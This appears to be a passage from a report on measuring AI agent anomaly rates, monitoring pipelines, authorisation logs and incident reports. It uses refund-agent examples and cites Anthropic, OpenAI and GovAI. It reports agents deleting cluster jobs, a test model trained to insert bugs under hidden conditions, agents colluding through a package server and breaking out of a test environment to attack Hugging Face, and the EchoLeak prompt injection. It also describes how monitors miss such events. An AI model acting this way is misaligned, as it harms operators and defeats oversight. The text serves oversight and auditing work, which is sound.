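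The bound applies to each severity class separately, using the recall for that class. It also assumes that the monitor was working, but monitors can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes one such failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of their flags. A flag count for that traffic would have been zero across about 133 million exchanges, because recall was zero. A later review of the retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. An operator can guard against such a failure by regularly sending known bad cases through the live monitor and reporting how many it flags.

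Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with agents. Copies of one model tend to behave alike when given the same instructions and the same kind of task. If 10,000 runs consist of 100 batches, and all the runs within each batch behave alike, they count as closer to 100 independent cases. At 50% recall, this raises the bound from 0.06% to 6%. Agents that exchange messages can also go wrong together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A thousand clean runs before agents begin to coordinate give little information about the runs afterwards.

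The assumption fails more completely when there is an adversary. A fraudster who has found a request that tricks the refund agent will choose when and how often to use it, so the rate in ordinary months does not predict the rate during an attack. The assumption also fails for an agent that behaves badly only under particular conditions. Anthropic describes a test model that it trained to insert bugs into code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file. The company's audit for hidden misbehaviour did not detect this model, although its monitoring of agents did. Anthropic says that the way its staff currently use the model would not trigger the behaviour, but that a new tool or harness might. For agents of this kind, the bound applies only to the conditions in which the runs took place.

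### Losses between the agent and the person who acts

A flag protects people only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. For that to happen, the anomaly must occur in activity that the monitor reads, the monitor must flag it, any automatic filter must keep the flag, and a human reviewer must recognise the problem and escalate it.

Suppose that 90% of anomalies fall in monitored activity, the monitor flags 80% of these, the filter keeps 80% of the true flags, reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, and they escalate 90% of what they recognise. Then only about 47% of anomalies (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the person who could respond, even though no stage loses more than a fifth of the cases. An operator that counts only escalated cases should use 47% as *s* in the calculations above. If it used the monitor's 80%, it would report only about 58% of the real number.

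Each stage's percentage has to be measured on cases that passed the previous stage. Reviewers may recognise 90% of a typical set of anomalies but a higher share of those the monitor caught, because the monitor missed the subtle ones. The safest method is to send test cases through the whole pipeline and count how many come out at the end.

Anthropic's April report supplies real figures for several stages. One monitor reads single outputs, including the model's reasoning. A second also reads the prompt, which contains earlier steps of the task. In the most commonly used agent harnesses, the second monitor samples 25% of the exchanges that contain consequential tool calls. If Anthropic samples each exchange independently, a task with ten of them has a 94% chance that the monitor will read at least one. For other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, the sampling rate is 0.2%, and the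 same task has about a 2% chance. (The second monitor also reads anything that the first has flagged.)

An automatic second stage then discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 tasks a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four passed. That result is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not test the first monitor's filter this way, and it regularly updates the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

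Such a pipeline can lose an anomaly after the monitor has flagged it. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the routes to catastrophe that most concern the company. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's internal use, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. A filter designed for one severity class can evidently work well for that class and still make the published rate for another meaningless.

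Gaps in monitoring coverage can be the largest source of loss, since no later step can recover what no monitor read. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose use of AI the company neither logged nor monitored. An agent working for this employee started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an Anthropic post from the end of August, reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

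### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined what developers disclose about offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's work afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't assess how well the monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI works overall. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

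The complaint about Anthropic is that it reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions), but not how often these attacks get past the later filters in the pipeline and reach a human reviewer. The test with five transcripts provides a little evidence about this second rate, for one of the two monitors.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The objection is strong, because the overlap between two searches can indicate how many cases both missed only if the cases that are easy for one to find are no easier than average for the other. Employees and monitors probably both find the blatant cases, so the monitor could flag everything employees flag and still have low recall for subtle cases.

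GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble those that a real misaligned agent might carry out.

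For a given type of deployment, multiplying the first three shares gives a rough estimate of the end-to-end recall that both formulas need, provided that the test attacks are realistic and real attacks are no more common in unmonitored activity than in monitored activity. The list is meant for judging a monitoring system. To estimate an anomaly rate, a reader also needs the number of flags on real traffic, the number that reviewers confirmed, and a breakdown by severity.

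OpenAI gave its main figures in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. As Tarre reports them, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of agent trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps) over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and none at the highest severity. Charnock and colleagues add that, according to OpenAI, less than 0.1% of traffic was not monitored.

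If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts occurred in at most 0.005% of trajectories, or one in 20,000. This alert rate is low, but converting it into an anomaly rate requires the number of alerts that came from tests, the number that reviewers confirmed as real, and the monitor's recall for moderate cases.

The count of zero for the most severe behaviour is even harder to interpret. With 20 million independent trajectories, the data would be consistent with up to six undetected cases if recall for that behaviour were 50%, and up to 300 if it were 1%. Severe misbehaviour might be easier to detect because its effects are larger, or harder because an agent capable of it might also conceal it. Agreement with employees' reports does not show which is true.

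The coverage figure also depends on its denominator. A 0.1% gap in 20 million trajectories would leave 20,000 unmonitored, and the riskiest work might be concentrated there. The figure seems to cover only some of OpenAI's activity. Tarre says the system covers standard internal deployments, and OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack in July. Charnock and colleagues conclude that high coverage in one category can leave important gaps in another. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

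Anthropic's later documents give more detail on coverage. According to the commentary on the August report, the report lists sampling rates for five types of traffic and estimates that about half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. The commentary also says that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If this second-hand claim is right, Anthropic sampled the wrong traffic most heavily. The July rate of fewer than 0.01% of completions applies only to the completions that Anthropic's monitors read. Anthropic calls this rate comparable to that of an earlier model, Mythos 5, but *CARE* advises comparing versions on a fixed set of test cases, because the denominator in live use changes.

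### The precedent of self-driving cars

California provides an older example of a self-reported safety rate. Companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had disengaged, or left autonomous mode. The rules counted a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over, and the company decided whether safety had required a takeover.

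Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Google said that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the great majority of these events routine. It judged its drivers' takeovers by using its own simulator to work out what the car would have done otherwise. The method was sensible and Google was open about it, but another company with the same cars and a more cautious reading of the rule could have reported a far higher rate.

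Later figures show how little readers could conclude from the published rates. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement per 206 miles for 2018 and one per 18,050 miles for 2019. That put it ahead of Waymo, the successor to Google's project, which reported one per 13,200. Baidu's cars may have improved greatly or driven easier routes, or the company may have changed how it classified takeovers. Its 2019 rate was also based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so its 95% confidence interval is about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which is too wide to rank Baidu above Waymo.

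The measure also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a company could improve its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over. An operator of AI agents could do the same by raising the threshold at which its monitor flags a run. California's companies at least shared a legal definition and a common denominator, and had to report every year, whereas developers who publish anomaly rates for their agents choose their own definition and denominator and decide whether and when to report.

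### The numbers that belong with a rate

A published anomaly rate needs at least the following beside it:

- the policy or baseline and its version, the severity scale, and who classified the cases;
- the period, the agents and harnesses, and the types of activity that the rate excludes;
- the count in each severity class, with blocked attempts listed separately and the operator's own tests removed;
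- the number of runs and of privileged actions, and the number of runs with missing records;
- coverage for each type of deployment;
- the number of flags, the number that people reviewed, and the number that they confirmed;
- end-to-end recall for each severity class, with the number and kind of test cases behind it, and the false-positive rate;
- a range for each estimate, or an upper bound where the count is zero;
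- the usual time from an anomaly to its detection.

In March the refund agent handled 20,000 conversations and paid 5,000 refunds under version 2 of the refund policy. The monitor checked every conversation, no records were missing, and the authorisation server blocked 12 further attempts. The monitor flagged 60 conversations within a day. Two members of staff reviewed them all and confirmed 8 improper refunds, none of them severe. The other 52 were false alarms, or 0.26% of normal conversations. The shop had also planted 200 minor and 50 severe violations, modelled on past frauds. Its staff caught 160 of the minor ones and 40 of the severe ones, a recall of 80% in each class. The shop therefore estimates that the agent made about 10 minor improper refunds, or 0.2% of all refunds, with a range of 4 to 20 if the recall figure is right. It found no severe improper refunds, and the upper bound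 for these is 0.075% of all refunds, or about four.

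## Authorisation logs and policy exceptions

A £180 refund breaks the shop's policy unless somebody approved a grant for it. The payment gateway's record looks the same either way, so a checker needs an authorisation log to count violations. This log is the authorisation server's record of who allowed which action and when.

### How an agent gets permission

One common basis for such permissions is OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect a calendar app to an email account without giving it the password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply OAuth to agents. (Theirs is the draft whose rule on approval clicks mattered in the email case.) With a set-up of this kind, a £180 refund would go through five steps:

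1. The harness asks the authorisation server for permission to pay £180 on a particular order. It proves its identity with a short-lived credential.
2. The server applies the shop's policy and finds that a person has to decide. It sends a notification to a supervisor's phone, and she signs in.
3. The supervisor sees the order, the amount and the card, and approves. The server logs her approval.
4. The server issues a grant, which reaches the harness as an access token. The token identifies the agent, the person or system it acts for, the service that should accept it and the actions it allows.
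5. The harness presents the token with the payment request, and the receiving service checks it before any money moves.

The supervisor delegates authority here. The customer asked for the money but can't delegate authority, because he has no power over the shop's account. The model never holds the token. The draft forbids giving a model access to credentials, because a customer's message could contain instructions that cause the model to reveal them.

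An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. This is a valid grant and appears in the same log, so treating every grant as a human approval would overcount human approvals.

### Scope, expiry and the check before payment

A grant's scope is the set of actions it allows, which can be as wide as "pay refunds" or as narrow as "pay £180 on order 5512 to the card used for the purchase". Ordinary access tokens tend to have a wide scope. Kasselman and colleagues note that one token can usually authorise several transactions, so a thief who finds it in a log file could use it for a different payment. Inside a service made of many components, they recommend replacing the access token with a transaction token, which works for only one transaction and becomes invalid if anyone changes the amount.

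The expiry is the time after which services must refuse the grant. A short expiry limits the damage if a grant is stolen. It also makes it less likely that the facts behind an approval will change before the grant is used. For example, a supervisor who approved a refund on Monday might not have approved it on Thursday, after the customer's bank had already reversed the charge. The server can also revoke a grant before it expires, and the draft forbids services from continuing to use a stored copy of the old decision.

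The receiving service can verify the token's signature itself or check with the server that the token is still valid. It then compares the request with the token's scope. If only the harness makes this comparison, a fault in the harness can let an out-of-scope payment through. Zhao advises the firm in his example to check grants at the mail gateway before delivery. An outside payment gateway will probably not read a shop's grants, but the shop could route refunds through its own small payment service, which the agent's team cannot change. That service should mark each grant as used. Otherwise a harness that retries after a timeout could pay the same £180 twice on one approval.

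### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the refund agent delegates payments to a second agent. The refund agent's token can be used to obtain a new one that covers only this payment. Forwarding the original token is easier, but it gives the payment agent every power the refund agent has, including access to customers' messages. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding tokens in this way.

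The log then has to show the whole chain, from the supervisor to the refund agent to the payment agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing audit systems often record isolated events and do not consistently show who delegated what to whom. If the log held only the last link, a checker would find a payment agent with a valid token from another agent, but no mention of a person.

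A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a sub-agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so every task looks as though the user authorised it. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as that agent's own choice, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back.

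On a platform that hosts many agents for each customer, the log must also identify the individual agent. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, a draft from Anthropic, Carleton (2026) proposes identifiers that the platform never reassigns, so an old log entry cannot later refer to a newer agent.

### The fields of an authorisation log

A checker who wants to match refunds to approvals needs at least these fields:

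| Field | Entry for the £180 refund | What it lets a checker establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, instance 412 | Which agent received permission |
| Acting for | Customer-service department | Whose authority the agent used |
| Action | Pay a refund | What kind of action the grant covers |
| Recipient | The card used for order 5512 | Whether the money went where the approver agreed |
| Amount (for a document, the file's hash) | £180 | Whether the agent paid what the approver saw |
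| Policy version | Refund limit, version 2 | Which rule applied |
| Approver | Supervisor's account, signed in with a passkey | Whether a person decided, and who |
| Decision and times | Approved 14:02, expires 15:02, one use | Whether approval came first and was still valid |
| Parent grant | None | Where delegated authority came from |
| Linking identifier | Grant and order numbers | Which payment belongs to this grant |

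Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum of seven items for each audit event: the agent, the party it acts for, the tool, the action with the decision, the time with a linking identifier, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation. The list does not include the recipient, amount, policy version or approver. The refund agent acts for a department but a supervisor gives approval, so recording the party it acts for does not identify the approver.

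Storing a fingerprint of the whole request could fill part of this gap. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record containing a fingerprint of the request's exact bytes, made before the system sends it, and a closing record containing a fingerprint of what the system sent. A checker could then detect a change from £180 to £1,800 between approval and dispatch. The proposal comes from one author at a software company, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

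A log this detailed contains personal data. The shop can store a reference to the card instead of the card number. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or hash of each token rather than the token itself, which a thief could use.

### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

If only the agent's own interface records a click, that click is a confirmation rather than a grant of authorisation. Zhao proves that this difference limits what anyone can conclude from a check.

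Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the amount and card for each refund above £100. For one refund of £180, the independent records do not show such an approval. Perhaps only the harness recorded it, or the server recorded an approval without the amount. Zhao calls a check sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. In this situation, no sound check can return "supported" for the claim that the refund was approved as the policy requires.

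The reason is that the records could be the same whether or not the supervisor approved £180. If only the harness recorded her approval, it could have written the same line without any click. If the server omitted the amount, she might have approved £80. The gateway shows a payment of £180 in either case. As with the email missing from the agent's log, identical records must lead to the same verdict, so the verdict would also be "supported" if she had not approved £180, and it would be wrong.

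The proof relies on the possibility that an operator's records include approvals that never happened. Zhao assumes that operators never invent actions, but this assumption does not extend to approvals, because an invented approval would help the operator.

The result rules out only the verdict "supported". A complete grant log with no grant for the refund would still contradict the claim.

An operator can still let users approve actions with a click if it passes the click to the authorisation server, though Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol they suggest for this is poorly suited to approvals requested mid-task. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual IETF proposal, has the user confirm the agent's proposed operation with the server. The resulting token can carry a hash of the user's original request, so an auditor who also has the request could check that the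 token belongs to it.

### Standing permissions, approvals, exceptions and violations

"Authorised" can cover several quite different situations, and a report that merges them hides how much anyone actually decided.

| Category | Refund example | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | The policy lets the agent pay up to £100 unaided | The policy version in force |
| One-off approval | A supervisor approves £180 on order 5512 | A grant for that refund, approved beforehand |
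| Recorded exception | For five days the agent may pay up to £150 unaided on a recalled kettle | Owner, reason, scope and expiry, recorded beforehand |
| Violation | The agent pays £180 with no grant or exception | The payment, and complete logs that contain neither |

A policy exception is a recorded decision to let an agent act outside a rule, or to switch off a safeguard, for a stated scope and time. The record names an owner, who is responsible for the exception, and gives a reason, so that someone can later judge whether it was justified. The scope and expiry date keep the exception from being applied more widely or for longer than intended. An exception that the organisation renews every month has become a standing permission and belongs in the policy, where buyers and auditors will look for it.

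A policy exception covers only actions taken after it was approved. If the agent pays £150 on Tuesday and a manager signs the exception on Wednesday, the payment is still a violation. The shop can report that the manager accepted it afterwards, but should keep it in the row for violations.

Standing permissions also need scrutiny because they accumulate easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, so in practice they allow nearly anything. A user who meant to skip a few routine questions may have given the agent permission to delete the project. A company that reports "all commands ran under user permissions" should say how broad those permissions were.

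### Switching off a monitor or filter

An operator who disables a monitor needs to report the change as an exception, even if the agent keeps obeying every rule, because nobody can rely on the monitor's count for that period. For example, Anthropic's contractor traffic ran for months without its biology classifiers. An exception entry with an owner and an expiry date would have forced somebody to recheck that setting.

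An exception that switches off monitoring needs different figures from one that permits extra refunds. If the shop switches off its monitor for nine hours in a month of 10,000 refunds, about 120 refunds go unmonitored. Recording this only as "one exception" would be accurate but tell readers little, so the report should give the hours, the number of refunds, the amount of money involved, and whether anyone reviewed the records afterwards. The unmonitored refunds keep their original categories, since a supervisor may still have approved some of them.

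Who switched off the safeguard also matters, because a manager can record an exception but an agent has no authority to grant itself one. The default rules in Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code block the agent from disabling logging or changing its own permission settings. An agent that did either without permission would have committed a violation, even if nothing else went wrong.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Users can decide this for themselves on a hobby project, but a company that claims its staff approve the agent's commands needs to record an exception for each bypassed session, because otherwise the claim is inaccurate.

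### One month of refunds

In December the shop's agent pays 10,000 refunds. A checker starts from the payment gateway's list, which includes any refunds missing from the harness's log. The standing permission covers the 9,700 refunds of £100 or less. For each of the other 300, the checker looks for an unused, unexpired grant that matches the order, card and amount and that a person approved before the payment. If there is none, it looks for an exception.

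| Category | Refunds | Share of all refunds | Share of refunds above £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | 9,700 | 97% | – |
| Matching grant | 260 | 2.6% | 86.7% |
| Recorded exception | 30 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Unmatched | 10 | 0.1% | 3.3% |

Of the 300 refunds that needed more than the standing permission, one in thirty had no valid basis on record. The shop should publish this figure first, with the full table beside it. The overall figure, that 99.9% of refunds were authorised, is less useful because it includes 9,700 refunds that needed no approval and so provide no evidence of how well the approval process works.

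An unmatched refund is not necessarily improper, because the authorisation server's log may be incomplete. Suppose the log is complete for six of the ten unmatched refunds, and an employee clicked "approve" in the agent's chat window for four of those six. All six are violations, including the four with clicks. The other four refunds fall in two hours for which the log is lost, so whether they are violations cannot be determined. The violation rate among refunds above £100 is therefore between 2% and 3.3%.

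Because of the 30 exceptions, the shop's claim that "a person approved a grant for every refund above £100" would be false even without the ten unmatched refunds. The shop would have to add "or a recorded exception covered it".

The checker should also match each grant to a payment. If the server issued 275 grants for single refunds and only 260 led to a payment, someone should check whether the other 15 customers received their money by another route. The small refunds need checking too, because if an agent paid £180 as two refunds of £90, both would be counted among the 9,700. Grouping payments by order would reveal this.

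Policy changes can distort comparisons between months. If the shop raised the ceiling to £200 in January, the standing permission would cover most refunds that now need a grant, and the unmatched count would drop even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The report should therefore give the policy version beside the figures.

### What an approval proves about the approver

A grant shows that someone signed in to the supervisor's account and approved £180 to a particular card, but not that the supervisor read the amount. Much of the value of human approval depends on people reading what they approve, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence on how they handle such requests.

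Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its August 2026 post gives 97%. The high acceptance rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do not approve everything, though they may reject plans more often because they dislike the design than because they spot a danger.

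A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

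Fatigue seems to be part of the explanation. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been careless from the beginning, which could account for some of the drop.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify making automatic approval, which it calls auto mode, the default. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than a supervisor who pays out her employer's money. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that an operator should test its own approvers rather than assume they do well.

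Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model did the grading and because users chose their own mode, so they may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vaguer instruction as consent. For example, it accepted a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

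Automatic approval also changes what a log entry means. New Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans began to use auto mode by default on 14 August 2026. A command that the auto mode classifier clears may be safer than one that a tired user approves, but no person has approved it. The approver field has to state whether a person or a program made the decision, and a company that claims human approval can count only the commands that people approved.

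Several measures would help readers judge the approvers. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance proposal from IBM staff, suggests logging whether the reviewer approved, modified or denied each request and tracking how often reviewers override the agent. Alerts also need to cover excessive approval. Microsoft's *Post-Market Monitoring and Incident Reporting*, a guide for its agent software, suggests an alert when reviewers reject more than half of all requests, but none when they approve nearly all of them. The shop could add an alert for excessive approval and record how long each decision took. It could also plant a few improper refund requests every month and publish the share that supervisors stopped, provided the payment service blocks any they miss.

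### Approving a batch or each action

If approvers tire, a natural remedy is to ask them less often. Suppose a kettle recall produces 40 refunds of about £120 each. A supervisor could approve each refund separately, or approve a single grant that lists all 40 orders, cards and amounts.

If the approver reviews each refund separately, she sees one set of facts at a time and a careless click releases only £120. But she also gets 40 nearly identical prompts, which encourage her to click without reading. If she reviews the refunds as a batch, she can see the £4,800 total, notice that one order appears twice and focus on the unusual entries, but a careless click releases the full amount.

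Zhao favours scoped batches through the authorisation server over separate confirmations in the agent's interface, because a batch grant can still be checked. He is right about the records, but he does not test whether people judge batches better. The higher rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is encouraging, but a plan for a coding task has little in common with a list of payments.

The way a grant defines a batch matters more than the size of the batch. A grant that lists 40 orders limits the agent to specific refunds, whereas a grant for "recall refunds up to £150" lets the agent choose the orders. The second kind works like a temporary standing permission, so it could not satisfy a policy that requires a person to approve each recipient and amount. The shop could sensibly use listed batches for similar refunds where mistakes would be tolerable, with a cap on the total and an expiry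 the same day. Each £5,000 payment or account deletion should still have its own approval, and these requests will be few enough for a supervisor to read properly.

A monthly report should state both the number of grants and the number of refunds they covered, because one grant can cover several refunds. For example, "260 approved refunds" could be the result of 260 decisions or of only seven.

### Laws and standards

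The table gives the position around the end of September 2026, mostly as Zhao records it.

| Text | Status | Bearing on authorisation logs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Law; duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic event logs, and conditions for human oversight |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026 | Logging by AI systems |
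| prEN 18229-1 | European standard under approval | Logging by AI systems |
| AI Identity Management System | IETF working-group draft | Grants, confirmations and minimum audit fields |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | Published in December 2025; voluntary | Security risks, including misuse of tools and privileges |

An amending regulation of July 2026 set the AI Act's current dates. Microsoft's guide still gives 2 August 2026, so operators should check the dates in compliance documents written before the change. Article 12 does not require the log to identify an approver or an amount. Article 14 is more relevant to fatigue because it requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A log of approvals does not prove that overseers can do either, even if it contains many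 of them.

The ISO and European standards may eventually supply the missing detail, but Zhao could not obtain either text, so it is unclear whether they require a record of the recipient, the amount or the approver. The IETF draft is public, though Kasselman and colleagues' original version is no longer active because a working group adopted it and continues it under a new name. The draft's requirements apply to software that claims to follow it and create no legal duty. The draft also lets each operator set its own policy, so a shop could let its agent refund any amount while its software followed the draft exactly.

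A list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, fills one gap in the IETF draft. According to Zhao, OWASP uses the list's entry on tool misuse to ask operators to log the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. The list is voluntary, however, and a refund agent probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. A buyer who wants the log to include the recipient, amount, policy version and approver will therefore have to require those fields in the contract.

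## Incident logs and incident reports

An authorisation log can show that an agent paid £180 without permission, but not why it did so, who lost money, or when anyone at the shop found out. Those facts belong in an incident record, and somebody has to decide how much of it people outside the shop can see.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or crossed a boundary. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, whether or not the agent has acted. If the refund agent's token allows payment to any card, the shop has a hazard, even in a month when every refund reaches the right customer. If the agent then tries to send £500 to a stranger's card, that is a near miss if the payment service refuses and an incident if the money goes out.

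Definitions differ on whether a boundary crossing that does no harm counts as an incident. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect people's rights, or damage to property or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from this definition. Under it, an agent that breaks out of its test environment and then does nothing would be a hazard rather than an incident.

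The broader definition suits an internal log better, because the breakout shows that a control failed, whatever the agent did afterwards. Anyone who publishes a count has to state which definition they used, since the two can give very different totals.

### What to keep and what to send

An incident log is the operator's internal file. It should keep everything that might help an investigator, including material that later proves irrelevant. An incident report is a selection from that file that the operator sends to a regulator, a victim or the public. The operator has to leave some things out, because the log may contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. But whoever writes the report can also leave out whatever embarrasses the company.

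Ezell and colleagues propose that, by default, an incident report include the exact model and system version, the tools and what they allow the agent to do, and a redacted activity log. The developer would keep the complete logs, the history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the event, and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, METR's list of questions for an investigation also covers which safeguards were active and whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other agents. The fields below draw on both lists.

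| Field | Internal log | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Times | When the event began, when anyone first saw a sign of it, when staff understood it, when they stopped it | The same, and when the operator told those affected |
| Agent | Versions of model, harness and tools, with all run settings | Versions and non-sensitive settings |
| Safeguards | Every monitor and limit, and whether it was on | The same |
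| Activity | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning | Redacted extracts |
| Effects | Each account or system the agent touched | Who was affected, how many, and what they lost |
| Cause | Competing explanations and the evidence for each | The likeliest cause and what remains unknown |
| Response | Each decision and who made it | What the operator changed, and when |

Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover the incident. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some incidents take far longer than 30 days to discover, so the paper suggests keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or use people's accounts.

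Public databases contain much less than either column of the table. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, which draws on news articles. According to its AI-generated summary, several developers complained of deleted files. Without the logs, nobody can tell from such an entry whether the agent misread its instructions or a faulty tool deleted more than the agent requested.

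### Telling causes apart

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are the same wherever the agent works, and include its training data and learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, which is roughly what other authors call the harness. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term describes faults in the agent's observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

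Suppose the refund agent refunds £60 for a kettle that cost £40. The payment gateway's record will show £60 whatever the cause. The harness may have passed the model the total for the whole order (a system factor), or the order tool may have returned an old price (a contextual factor). The model may also have output £60 even though the tool returned £40 (a cognitive error). The shop needs to know which of these happened, because repairing the tool will not help if the harness caused the error.

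The paper maps each kind of information to the causes it can reveal. Logs from the harness's components and records of system changes can reveal system factors. Users' prompts, retrieved web pages and details of the tools can reveal contextual factors. Among the activity logs, only the model's reasoning, its outputs and metadata such as timestamps help identify cognitive errors. An operator that deletes reasoning text to save space therefore loses much of its evidence about why the agent misused a correct price. The reasoning text doesn't always match the computation that produced the action, so investigators may have to test an explanation by rerunning the agent with the same version, settings and tools.

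The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from its user's request or distinguished the two and followed the hidden instructions anyway. Better separation of sources would address the first fault and different training the second, so an outsider with only the advisories can't check whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

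### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in supposedly isolated environments, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and an internal research model that drove most of the attack.

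OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes warning signs that went back weeks. During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work alone left each other messages on an internal server for software packages, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Responders found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

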